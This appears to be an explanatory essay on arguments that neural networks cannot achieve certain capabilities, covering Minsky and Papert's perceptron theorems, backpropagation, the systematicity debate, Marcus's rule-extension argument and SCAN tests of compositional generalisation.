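# Arguments that neural networks cannot achieve certain capabilities, and how they have fared

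## What an architectural impossibility argument claims and how it can be judged

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. It learns the rules it follows from examples instead of having programmers write them. Frank Rosenblatt described an early one, the perceptron, in 1958, and the language models behind today's chatbots descend distantly from it. For most of the time since then, critics have argued that the design of neural networks prevents them from having some abilities. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain restricted perceptrons could not recognise some simple patterns. Others have since said that newer networks could not think systematically, know what words mean, reason or plan.

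An *architectural impossibility argument* is an argument that systems with a given architecture cannot have a certain capability, whatever their size or training. A network's *architecture* is the fixed design of its units, their connections and the order in which they compute. It does not include what the network learns, its training data or the other software developers put around it. If the argument is sound, forecasters can rule out the capability until someone changes the architecture. Forecasters who trust an unsound argument will underestimate what these systems could do.

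### From the perceptron to the reasoning model

Each unit, or "neuron", takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. Units form *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers pick out edges and basic shapes, while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects.

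Training starts with random weights. For each example, the training algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the right one, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make that error larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that makes it smaller. This method, called *gradient descent*, may stop at weights that no small change would improve, even if other weights would give a much smaller error.

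A single-layer perceptron has one layer of trainable weights and outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. With two inputs, this amounts to drawing a straight line across a sheet of paper and outputting yes for points on one side. A multilayer network has "hidden" layers between input and output, so it can combine many such lines into regions of almost any shape. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) repeats the standard result that a large enough multilayer network can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits, given a suitable *activation function* (the rule that turns a unit's sum into its output). This result doesn't establish how large the network has to be or whether training will find weights that compute the function.

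Most leading models today are transformers. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. *Attention* lets each position in the text draw on other positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. At the word "it", for example, the network can draw on the noun that "it" refers to. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*. In a language model, each pass yields one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question.

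Later additions got around some of these limits without replacing the transformer. *Chain of thought* is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, and theorists have proved that it lets a transformer solve a wider range of problems. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by rewarding correct results, to use long chains of thought. In *tool use*, software around the model carries out requests the model writes, such as running a program or searching the web, and returns the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other components. An argument that a model cannot do something may not apply to a system that includes the model.

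### Three meanings of "cannot"

An *expressivity limit* means that no setting of a network's weights makes it compute a given function. For example, some older language models represented a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. As Millière and Buckner point out, such a model treats "a law book" and "a book law" as the same thing. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the two phrases get the same representation whatever values training gives the vectors. More data or longer vectors would not help. But the limit is narrow, and the proof does not apply to transformers, because they add information about each word's position to its vector.

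With a *learnability limit*, by contrast, suitable weights exist but training does not find them. One example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell is dead. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) set the 25 weights of a tiny network by hand so that it computed the next step without error. They then trained 64 copies from random starting weights, with a million examples each, and three found a solution. Networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time.

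The difficulty was real, but it depended on the choice of activation function rather than applying to neural networks in general. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, tried ten activation functions in the same small design. All 16 runs failed with the usual function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two other common functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, also failed in every run. But all 128 runs succeeded with a quadratic function whose coefficients the network could adjust. All 128 runs also succeeded with a slight variant of the usual function, although that network had only 23 trainable numbers.

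The gap between weights that exist and weights that training finds also appears in larger networks. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write the weights of a 57,289-parameter game-playing network directly, without training. The best of these networks solved 56% of the episodes on levels the language models had not seen. The same network trained on the levels the language models had been shown solved at most 11%. Lehmann warns that the comparison was uneven because the language models had read the games' source code, so the trained network's lack of that information accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

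Researchers can also mistake one kind of limit for the other. Parity is the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, recount that a 2020 proof ruled it out for transformers at unlimited input length, under two formal models of attention. Other theorists then relaxed the assumptions slightly, and the impossibility disappeared when Chiang and Cholak put back layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers contain. Yet transformers still failed to learn parity in practice. Hahn and Rofin attribute this to the fact that flipping any bit flips the answer. A transformer that responds so sharply to its input needs finely balanced weights, and on long inputs even a tiny change to them spoils the result. The difficulty disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps.

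Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, went further and proved that the weights for parity fill a region of zero volume among all possible weights, so random initialization almost certainly misses it. In their experiments, the bias against such functions persisted after training. But their theorem also applies to the trivial task of reporting the first bit of the string, which transformers learn well in experiments cited by Hahn and Rofin. These results are compatible because the theorem concerns a single network that must be right, by a fixed margin, at every input length, while experiments stop at some finite length. Still, a reader who took "provably unlearnable" as a forecast of what a trained transformer would do on ordinary inputs would have been right about parity but wrong about the first bit.

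A *performance failure* is a particular system failing a particular test, whatever the reason. The most popular example in 2024 was asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Most language models answered two. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes this error to the models' design, saying that a model receives a number that stands for a token, never the letters, and therefore cannot reason over the word. It also reports that ChatGPT answered correctly if the user first had it list the letters, and that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered correctly without this help in about 22 seconds.

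Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization explains why models miscount letters. They asked nine models to count letters in 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the others between 27.2% and 60.8%. Giving the models each word letter by letter did not improve accuracy. Letting them reason before answering did, and GPT-4o then solved all four of the paper's word tasks perfectly. Tokenization may still contribute to the errors, because a model trained on word fragments may have had too little practice with single letters. But the improvement with reasoning shows that GPT-4o was already able to count letters.

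Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models: neither one success nor one failure proves whether a model has a capacity. A model may succeed from memory if the test questions were in its training data, and it may fail because of how it was tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

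### The bridging premise

An architectural impossibility argument usually starts from a premise about structure, either a theorem or only an observation, and ends with a conclusion about a capability. It also needs a *bridging premise* that the limit shown in the restricted setting applies to real systems doing the real task. Critics seldom prove this premise, and quite often they do not state it.

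Suppose a network reads text through a window of 100 words, and its output depends on nothing else. A critic proves that it must give the same answer about any two novels that end with the same 100 words. This is the structural premise, and it is beyond dispute. The critic concludes that networks of this kind cannot follow the plot of a novel. That conclusion follows only if a system built on the network has no other way to carry information forward from earlier chapters.

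Now an engineer has the network read 50 words at a time and write a 50-word note after each portion. The note fills the other half of the window on the next pass. The theorem still holds for every single pass, but the system may now be able to say in the last chapter who stole the letter in the first. The note disproves the bridging premise. It is a *workaround*, a change that gives a system the capability without contradicting the original theorem.

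Some arguments give no premise linking how a system works to what it cannot do. Millière and Buckner call one such pattern the "Redescription Fallacy", in which a critic says that a language model merely predicts the next token, or merely multiplies matrices, and concludes that it cannot have some cognitive capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. Even if the description is accurate, the critic still has to show that a system that fits it cannot do the task.

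Some limits are real but too general to be useful. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, observes that no language model, however large or well trained, will solve every possible reasoning problem. This follows from a classical result in logic that applies to every algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect less of a transformer than of any other program. Arkoudas instead bases the case against GPT-4 on its actual answers.

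### Four verdicts

Judging an impossibility argument requires knowing the exact claim, its date, the system it was about and the later evidence. The date matters because terms change meaning. In 1969, "neural network" could mean a device with one trainable layer. In 2020, "language model" meant a transformer answering directly, but people now use the term for a reasoning model that can run programs it has written. A newer system's success may therefore refute an older claim or be irrelevant to it.

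A claim is *refuted* when a system it covers does what the claim says is impossible. If the critic of the 100-word window had said that no system built on such a network could follow a novel's plot, with or without notes, a single system that did so would refute the claim. The novel would have to be new, so that the system could not take its answers from memorised reviews.

Once the note-taking system works, the verdict *true as proved but not reaching the capability claimed* fits the critic's original argument. The theorem about a single pass is still true, and a designer may still need it, for instance to work out how much the notes have to hold, but it does not support the claim about novels.

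Other claims are *still standing*. Suppose the critic says that the note-taking system cannot recite every possible novel word for word. There are far more possible novels than possible 50-word notes, so some novels must share a note, and no amount of training will let the system recover both from it. A claim can also stand merely because nobody has yet built a counterexample, which is much weaker support than a proof.

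The remaining cases are *undecided because the parties disagree on what would count*. The critic might agree that every answer is correct but say that manipulating notes is not really following a story. Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a machine is competent because it reaches the answer differently from people. They would accept a general method of addition, however unlike the human one, but not a giant table of memorised sums, because it could not handle a new sum. That suggests testing the note-taking system on stranger and longer books. If the critic would not accept success there either, more testing will not settle the disagreement.

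## Perceptrons (1969): parity and connected figures

The first famous argument of this kind came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had by then experimented with Rosenblatt's design, many hoping it would learn to recognise patterns in images. Rosenblatt and colleagues had proved that if some setting of the perceptron's weights performed a task, training would eventually find one. But Minsky and Papert (1967) reported in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that they had looked for research into which tasks had such a setting and found none. They set out to answer this question of expressivity.

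### A vote among limited views

The input to their machine is a grid of squares, each black or white. The machine first evaluates a fixed set of *predicates*, each a yes-or-no question about some of the squares. It then combines the answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) as a single-layer perceptron does, by checking whether their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the predicates.

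Minsky and Papert illustrate this with a seesaw that has seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Each predicate is true if a particular place holds a pebble, and the weights run from −3 at the left end to 3 at the right. The seesaw tips to the right if the weights for the occupied places add up to more than zero.

If there were no limits on predicates, a single predicate could do the whole task and there would be nothing to prove. The lecture notes *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) make a similar point, that with enough predicates a perceptron can classify anything perfectly. So Minsky and Papert limited how many squares each predicate could depend on. The *order* of a task is the smallest k for which a weighted vote can perform it using predicates that each depend on at most k squares.

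The seesaw task has order 1. Recognising a convex figure, one without dents or holes, has order at most 3. Each predicate covers two squares and the one midway between them, and is true if the outer two are black and the middle one is white. The machine accepts the figure if no predicate is true. A property of the whole figure can therefore have a low order.

The simplest task that defeats order 1 is *exclusive or*, or XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit gives the inputs weights a and b and outputs yes when the total exceeds t. To compute XOR, it must satisfy four conditions:

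- Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, answer yes: a > t
- Only the second on, answer yes: b > t
- Both on, answer no: a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training will find weights that work.

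A hidden layer of two units solves the problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, and the other when both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's and switches on if the result is above zero, which happens only when exactly one input is on.

### Why parity needs a view of everything

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs by testing whether the number of black squares is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that parity's order equals the number of squares in the grid. On a 100-by-100 grid, at least one predicate must therefore depend on all 10,000 squares.

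The proof first rewrites every predicate in terms of *masks*, which are true exactly when all the squares in some set are black. This doesn't raise the order. The next step uses symmetry. Rearranging the black squares doesn't change how many there are, so a machine that computes parity must give the right answer under every rearrangement. Averaging its weights over all rearrangements therefore produces a machine that still works, because an average of totals on the correct side of the threshold is also on the correct side. After averaging, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

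The vote now depends only on n, the number of black squares. Those n squares satisfy n(n − 1)/2 masks of size two, which is a polynomial of degree 2 in n. For masks of size k the degree is k, so if no mask is larger than k, the total is a polynomial of degree at most k. To compute parity, the total must be on the "no" side at n = 0, on the "yes" side at n = 1, on the "no" side at n = 2, and so on up to the full grid. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times. This one has to cross once for every square in the grid, so k can't be smaller than the number of squares.

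Even a machine with large enough masks would be impractical. To compute parity by a vote among masks, it would need every possible mask, which means more than a million masks for 20 squares. Its weights would also grow so fast that, by Minsky and Papert's count, storing them would take twice as much memory as listing every figure with an even number of black squares.

Their other main example was *connectedness*, whether a figure is all in one piece. Their book starts with predicates that each depend on only a small region of the figure. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, illustrate the argument. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is loose. Moving one link down connects all three bars, but moving both leaves the top bar loose. No predicate depends on both ends, so the effects of moving the two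 links add up. Moving either link alone must raise the total past the threshold, so moving both raises it further, and the machine accepts a figure that is in two pieces. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the two links as the inputs.

Predicates that cover scattered squares could include both ends, but some would have to cover more squares as the grid grows. In 1967 Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares, and a note added before printing raised this to the square root. The bound is higher on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Minsky and Papert report that a 100 by 100 grid of this kind needs predicates that each cover many hundreds of squares.

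Both tasks are easy for a program that works step by step. To compute parity, it reads the squares in turn and stores only whether the count so far is odd or even. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert gave a procedure that traces the figure's outlines and keeps track of two positions, which takes about 27 bits of memory for 10,000 squares. They suspected that connectedness was inherently serial, so that a machine doing everything at once would need far more resources to solve it faster. Hahn and Rofin's work suggests that transformers show a similar contrast between step-by-step and all-at-once computation on parity.

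These theorems have held up well. *Minsky the Theorist* (2016), a blog post on Minsky's mathematical work, describes them as the first strong lower bounds for a large class of logic circuits, more than a decade ahead of their time. In 1991 Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman related perceptrons to circuits with a fixed number of layers and showed that even this more general kind of perceptron needs exponential size to compute parity.

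### From theorems to conjectures

None of this rules out networks with hidden layers. In the XOR network above, each hidden unit receives the whole input, as the parity theorem requires. To dismiss neural networks in general, a critic also had to assume that hidden layers would not help much. Minsky and Papert believed something close to this but never proved it.

Minsky and Papert knew of one such design, the Gamba machine, in which each predicate is a threshold unit that can see the entire grid. They showed that it computes parity with only one hidden unit per square. The first unit switches on when at least one square is black, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. They admitted that they did not understand such machines well, but they were "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties were beyond these machines.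 They conjectured that connectedness would take almost as many hidden units as there are closed curves on the grid, an enormous number.

The 1969 book called the extension to many layers "sterile", but presented this as an intuitive judgement for others to confirm or reject. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, Minsky and Papert wrote that almost nothing was known about what Gamba networks could compute, but that they believed such a network could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". Their own parity result was a counterexample, because no task on a given grid has a higher order than parity. The belief makes more sense as a claim about networks small enough to build. A Gamba machine can recognise any set of figures if it has one hidden unit for each figure, but most sets would require far too many units to build.

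Supporters of neural networks objected mainly to the book's scope. H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, wrote in a 1970 review that it dealt with "a severely limited class of machines" and that its title was "seriously misleading". Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had built trainable networks himself, also found the definition too narrow, and he considered the proofs largely irrelevant because they came a decade after Rosenblatt's perceptron. Rosenblatt had already proved that a perceptron with an unlimited number of intermediate units could solve any classification problem. That theorem is compatible with Minsky and Papert's because it doesn't limit the number of units or the inputs each one receives. For the same reason, it doesn't address their point about the resources a perceptron needs.

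Block was right about the scope, but the critics also lacked a good general method for training hidden layers. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, the training algorithm has to determine which of them to change, and Rosenblatt's rule adjusted only the final layer. Gradient descent did not help with hard-threshold units either, because a slight change to a hidden weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

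### Backpropagation and the 1988 edition

*Backpropagation* changed this. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so every small change in a weight affects the output, and then works backwards from the error. Suppose the XOR network's answer is too low. The first hidden unit has a positive connection to the output, so the algorithm adjusts that unit's incoming weights to make it more active. The second has a negative connection, so the algorithm makes it less active. In a deeper network, it repeats the calculation layer by layer until it has a correction for every weight. The network can then learn its own predicates, which the designer had to supply in Minsky and Papert's machine.

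David Rumelhart and colleagues made backpropagation widely known in 1986 and wrote that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". One of their networks learned XOR. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert pointed out that it took 2,232 training steps to learn this task, which has only four possible inputs. He asked whether it was more impressive that the network had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. Papert thought reports of powerful new mechanisms were seriously exaggerated, and wanted a theory of which tasks such a network would find easy or hard.

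In the epilogue to the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, also from 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that gradient descent would fail on large problems because it would get stuck at poor settings, need enormous weights or take far too long. They thought that no single uniform machine could handle more than a few of the many kinds of problem a mind has to solve, and that intelligence would need a "society" of different specialised programs.

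Minsky and Papert were wrong to predict that gradient descent would work less well as networks grew. Developers use it to train today's leading language models, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, already had 175 billion weights. Gradient descent can fail, as it did with the networks that never learned the Game of Life, but wider networks succeeded more often in those experiments.

The claim about uniform machines has not fared much better. A single transformer, with the same design throughout, can translate, write programs and discuss law. Its developers may connect it to search engines and other software, which looks a little like the society Minsky and Papert had in mind, but the network alone does far more than they thought possible. Their judgement that multilayer networks were sterile has also been refuted.

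Minsky and Papert's conjecture about connectedness on a Gamba machine concerns the number of units in a network with one hidden layer, so success with deeper networks does not refute it. But extra layers can make the limit irrelevant. The first layer of a deep network can mark one black square, and each later layer can mark every black square next to a marked one, until the marks stop spreading. The figure is connected if every black square ends up marked. A winding figure on a large grid could need thousands of such layers, but each one is simple, and the number of units stays far below the number of closed curves. Such a network still works step by step, as Minsky and Papert suspected the task required, though it spreads marks instead of tracing outlines.

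### Did the book end neural network research?

According to a popular story, *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks could not compute XOR, and researchers abandoned them until the 1980s. Papert retold it as a fairy tale in which two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, try to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks, so that her jealous sister, programmed AI, can keep the Defense Department's research money. In this version, which he attributed to supporters of neural networks, the book exposed real limits of one-layer networks but misleadingly suggested that such networks were the heart of the field. Papert replied that the aim was to understand neural networks, not to kill them, and that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do. But he also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and said that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go into misguided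 attempts at practical applications.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, he argues that researchers at the time could interpret the results in quite different ways. He attributes the official version, in which the approach had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules), whose proponents had their own funding and authority to defend. On this account, the book owed its reputation partly to the success of symbolic AI.

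Yuxi Liu, who has written a long essay on the controversy, gives a more technical explanation. Liu argues that neural networks declined in the 1960s because researchers could not scale them up, and revived when backpropagation made that possible. *Perceptrons* itself provides some support for this. Minsky and Papert report that the hundreds of earlier projects had generally disappointed, that the machines got much worse as tasks got harder, and that making them larger seldom helped. They were not neutral, but if they were right, the field was in trouble before the book appeared.

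Olazaran's thesis cannot settle how much these technical problems mattered, because it assumes that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and so cannot cause that ending. This assumption excludes an explanation like Liu's whatever the evidence. The two accounts can still be combined. The lack of a good way to train hidden layers explains why supporters had so little to show, and the rise of symbolic AI helps explain why others took a temporary problem for a permanent one. The book made that mistake look proven, but the evidence that the book alone ended the research is weak.

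## Systematicity and rules with variables

In 1988, the year Minsky and Papert reissued their book, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks on grounds unrelated to how many layers a network had or how well it trained. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, criticised *connectionism*, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple connected units. They argued that no such network could explain an ordinary fact about human thought. Their argument was about explanation, though many later readers took it as a claim about what networks can do. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a claim about what networks can do ten years later.

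### Thoughts with parts

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think other things of the same structure. They contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book, which may teach someone to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without teaching them to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same is true of most animals, so that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

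Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. This is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. *Classical* theories explain it. They hold that thoughts consist of reusable symbols, as sentences consist of words, and that mental processes respond to the way the symbols fit together.
4. Connectionist theories do not explain it, because nothing in a network's design requires a network that can represent one of these thoughts to be able to represent the other.
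5. Therefore the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast between classical and connectionist theories with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule: when an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, write P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for "C and D" or anything else of that form. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that switches on a node labelled "A". The first node has no meaningful parts, and the labels are only for the reader, since the machine would run the same way with any others. To infer C from "C and D", it needs two more nodes and another connection, which its designer may not have included.

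A network could therefore infer that John went to the store from a sentence about two or four people going, but not from one about three. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that people never have such gaps, but that networks normally would.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists could not explain systematicity by choosing to build only networks in which every node for "a loves b" has a partner for "b loves a". They objected that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. Connectionists would still have to describe a mechanism that makes all natural minds systematic, and the only one Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of was a classical architecture.

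This leaves the connectionist with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, the network does not explain systematicity. If they do have parts, and the network's operations respond to those parts, the network explains systematicity only because it is a symbol system built out of units. Connectionism would then be a theory of how the brain *implements* thought, and psychologists could ignore it much as they ignore biochemistry.

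In the second half of the dilemma, Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that if a network can implement a symbol system, it can do whatever that system does. They noted that connectionists accepted this too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about which theory explains the human mind, and it does not imply that there are tasks a network cannot do.

### Replies to the dilemma

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed that systematicity needed an explanation and that networks did not automatically provide one. He proposed using the *tensor product*, which combines a vector for a thing with a vector for the role it plays. Suppose the vector for John is 110 and the vector for the one who loves is 011. Multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second gives a grid with the rows 011, 011 and 000, which represents John as the lover. Adding a similar grid for the girl as the beloved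 gives the thought that John loves the girl. Since John has the same vector in either role, a network that can form this thought has what it needs to form the thought that the girl loves John.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the vector for John isn't physically present in the finished sum the way the word "John" is in a written sentence, so it can't cause the network's behavior. They added that a designer could just as easily build an unsystematic network from the same materials.

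The philosopher David Chalmers argued, also in 1990, that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if it worked, would rule out all systematic networks, including the ones they admit are possible, because it doesn't depend on whether a network implements a symbol system. He thought they had been misled by examples with one node per thought, since a pattern spread over many units can have a structure that a single node lacks. Chalmers also trained a network to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive version, without first unpacking the words. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already warned that a representation can be spread over many units without having meaningful parts. The experiment is a better reply than the general point about patterns, because the network's operation responded to the structure of the sentence.

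Antony (1991) argues in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* that the step from "classical theories best explain systematicity" to "the mind is classical" is an invalid inference to the best explanation. Antony also argues that the premise that classical and connectionist theories exclude each other begs the question. The first objection seems at least partly right, because connectionist research was young in 1988 and the lack of a rival explanation was weak evidence that there would never be one.

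Classical theories do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument but concede that someone could write a symbolic grammar with arbitrary gaps, for example one in which only Ann can introduce people to each other. They reply that the systematic grammar is simpler because it doesn't need the extra restriction. That makes systematicity a default of symbol systems, but leaves open whether training could make it a default of networks too.

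### Marcus and the missing digit

Fodor and Pylyshyn partly encouraged readers to treat their argument as a forecast. They wrote that on connectionist principles "gaps in cognitive competence should proliferate arbitrarily", and they guessed that networks were good for little beyond statistical inference. Researchers also needed something they could measure. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace the shift toward testing behaviour to psychology's habit of replacing a hidden property with a test for it. In 1994 Robert Hadley restated systematicity as a property of learners. A weakly systematic learner can handle a new sentence only if it has already met each word in the same grammatical position, while a strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions that are new for them. Researchers can check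 this by holding some sentences back from training, without knowing what happens inside the network.

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) tried to prove that the neural networks psychologists were then using could not learn to extend rules freely to new items. People do this routinely. An English speaker who is told that "blicket" is a verb can immediately say "blicketing". A computer program can do it easily because its rule contains a *variable*, a placeholder that anything can fill.

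The example in Marcus's *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, uses the simplest possible rule, which is to copy the input. The training examples are four binary numbers:

- 1010 → 1010
- 0100 → 0100
- 1110 → 1110
- 0000 → 0000

Marcus trained a network to copy its input, using only numbers ending in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few hidden units in between. Given 1111, it generally produced 1110, whereas people who see the same examples expect 1111.

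The network failed because of how backpropagation adjusts weights. It changes the connections from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input unit was always 0 in training, so its connections never changed. Backpropagation also corrects the weights feeding each output unit using that unit's own error, not the errors of the other output units. The correct value for the last output unit was always 0 in training, so it learned to produce 0. The output units do influence one another through the hidden units they share, but Marcus argued that this is not enough to extend the copying rule from three digits to the fourth. The network's answer was statistically reasonable, since no training example had a 1 in the last place.

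Training the last unit on both values in a different task did not help. Marcus trained another network to copy its input or invert it (turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), depending on an extra unit that acted as a switch. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, so every unit took both values, but to copy only those ending in 0, and it still could not copy 1111.

Marcus made clear that this is a limit on what networks can learn. Weights that copy every digit exist, with each input unit connected to the matching output unit. The limit also depends on how the designer encodes the input. A network that represents a whole number by the activity of one unit can learn to copy from a few examples and then copy any number. Marcus's claim concerns networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar method. Marcus argued that such a network can't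 extend a rule like copying beyond its *training space*, the set of inputs in which each feature has a value it also had somewhere in training. Marcus thought people could go beyond theirs, and cited an experiment with seven-month-old infants. After hearing two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", the infants looked longer at a flashing light when new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they followed it ("wo fe wo").

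Transformers avoid most of this problem. They use the same weights at every position in a text, so learning to copy a word in one position helps them copy it in others. They also process an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" as a series of familiar tokens, which usually puts it inside the training space. A token that never occurred in training would still cause trouble. Marcus had allowed for roughly this possibility, writing that an architecture that implements operations on variables might not have the limit. The proof therefore holds, but it does not show that neural networks in general cannot apply a rule to new words.

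### A rule entry that similarity cannot supply

A broader suspicion is that networks only *interpolate*, judging each new case by its similarity to training examples. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a case where this strategy must fail. The data were rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. A cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours (1 if an odd number of the three are 1). The three cells can form eight patterns. Gray trained small two-layer transformers to predict the rows but gave them no feedback wherever one chosen pattern occurred.

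Changing any digit flips parity, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour voting and several other methods based on similarity must therefore fail on the missing pattern, and these methods scored 0%. But the transformers also had indirect evidence, because they predicted four steps in a row, and a wrong guess at a hidden place caused errors in later predictions that did receive feedback.

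Some of the transformers used this evidence to recover the missing entry. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A rule with a wider neighbourhood was easier. With 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the model predicted only one step at a time. Gray also analysed two models that had recovered the parity entry perfectly and found that they computed exactly the right function.

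These results refute the claim that transformers can *only* interpolate, but they do not show how often large language models go beyond interpolation. They are also consistent with Marcus's theorem, because each digit of the missing pattern had taken the same value in other patterns, so the missing pattern was inside the training space.

### Learning to "jump twice"

The best-known test of systematic behaviour is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It is a toy language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which stands for a series of actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, means turning left twice and then jumping. A network's score depends heavily on which commands the researcher holds back from training.

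Baroni's review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports results for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks scored 100% when a random fifth of the commands was held out for testing. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own but other verbs in every combination. Anyone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks got only 12.5% of such commands right. They scored 2.5% when training left out every command that combined "around" with "right". Baroni presents these results as what Fodor and Marcus had conjectured.

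Networks also did poorly when the test required longer action sequences than training did. According to *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), the training commands in this version need up to 22 actions and the test commands need 24 to 48. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) reports that two transformers scored 0% on it and a recurrent network scored about 14%.

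Lake and Baroni wrote that the ability was "still beyond the grasp" of the best networks, but hoped that later ones would acquire it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) cast doubt on the test itself, reporting that quite simple models could do well on SCAN without generalising in the intended way. Convolutional networks, a design better known for image recognition, did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their remaining errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

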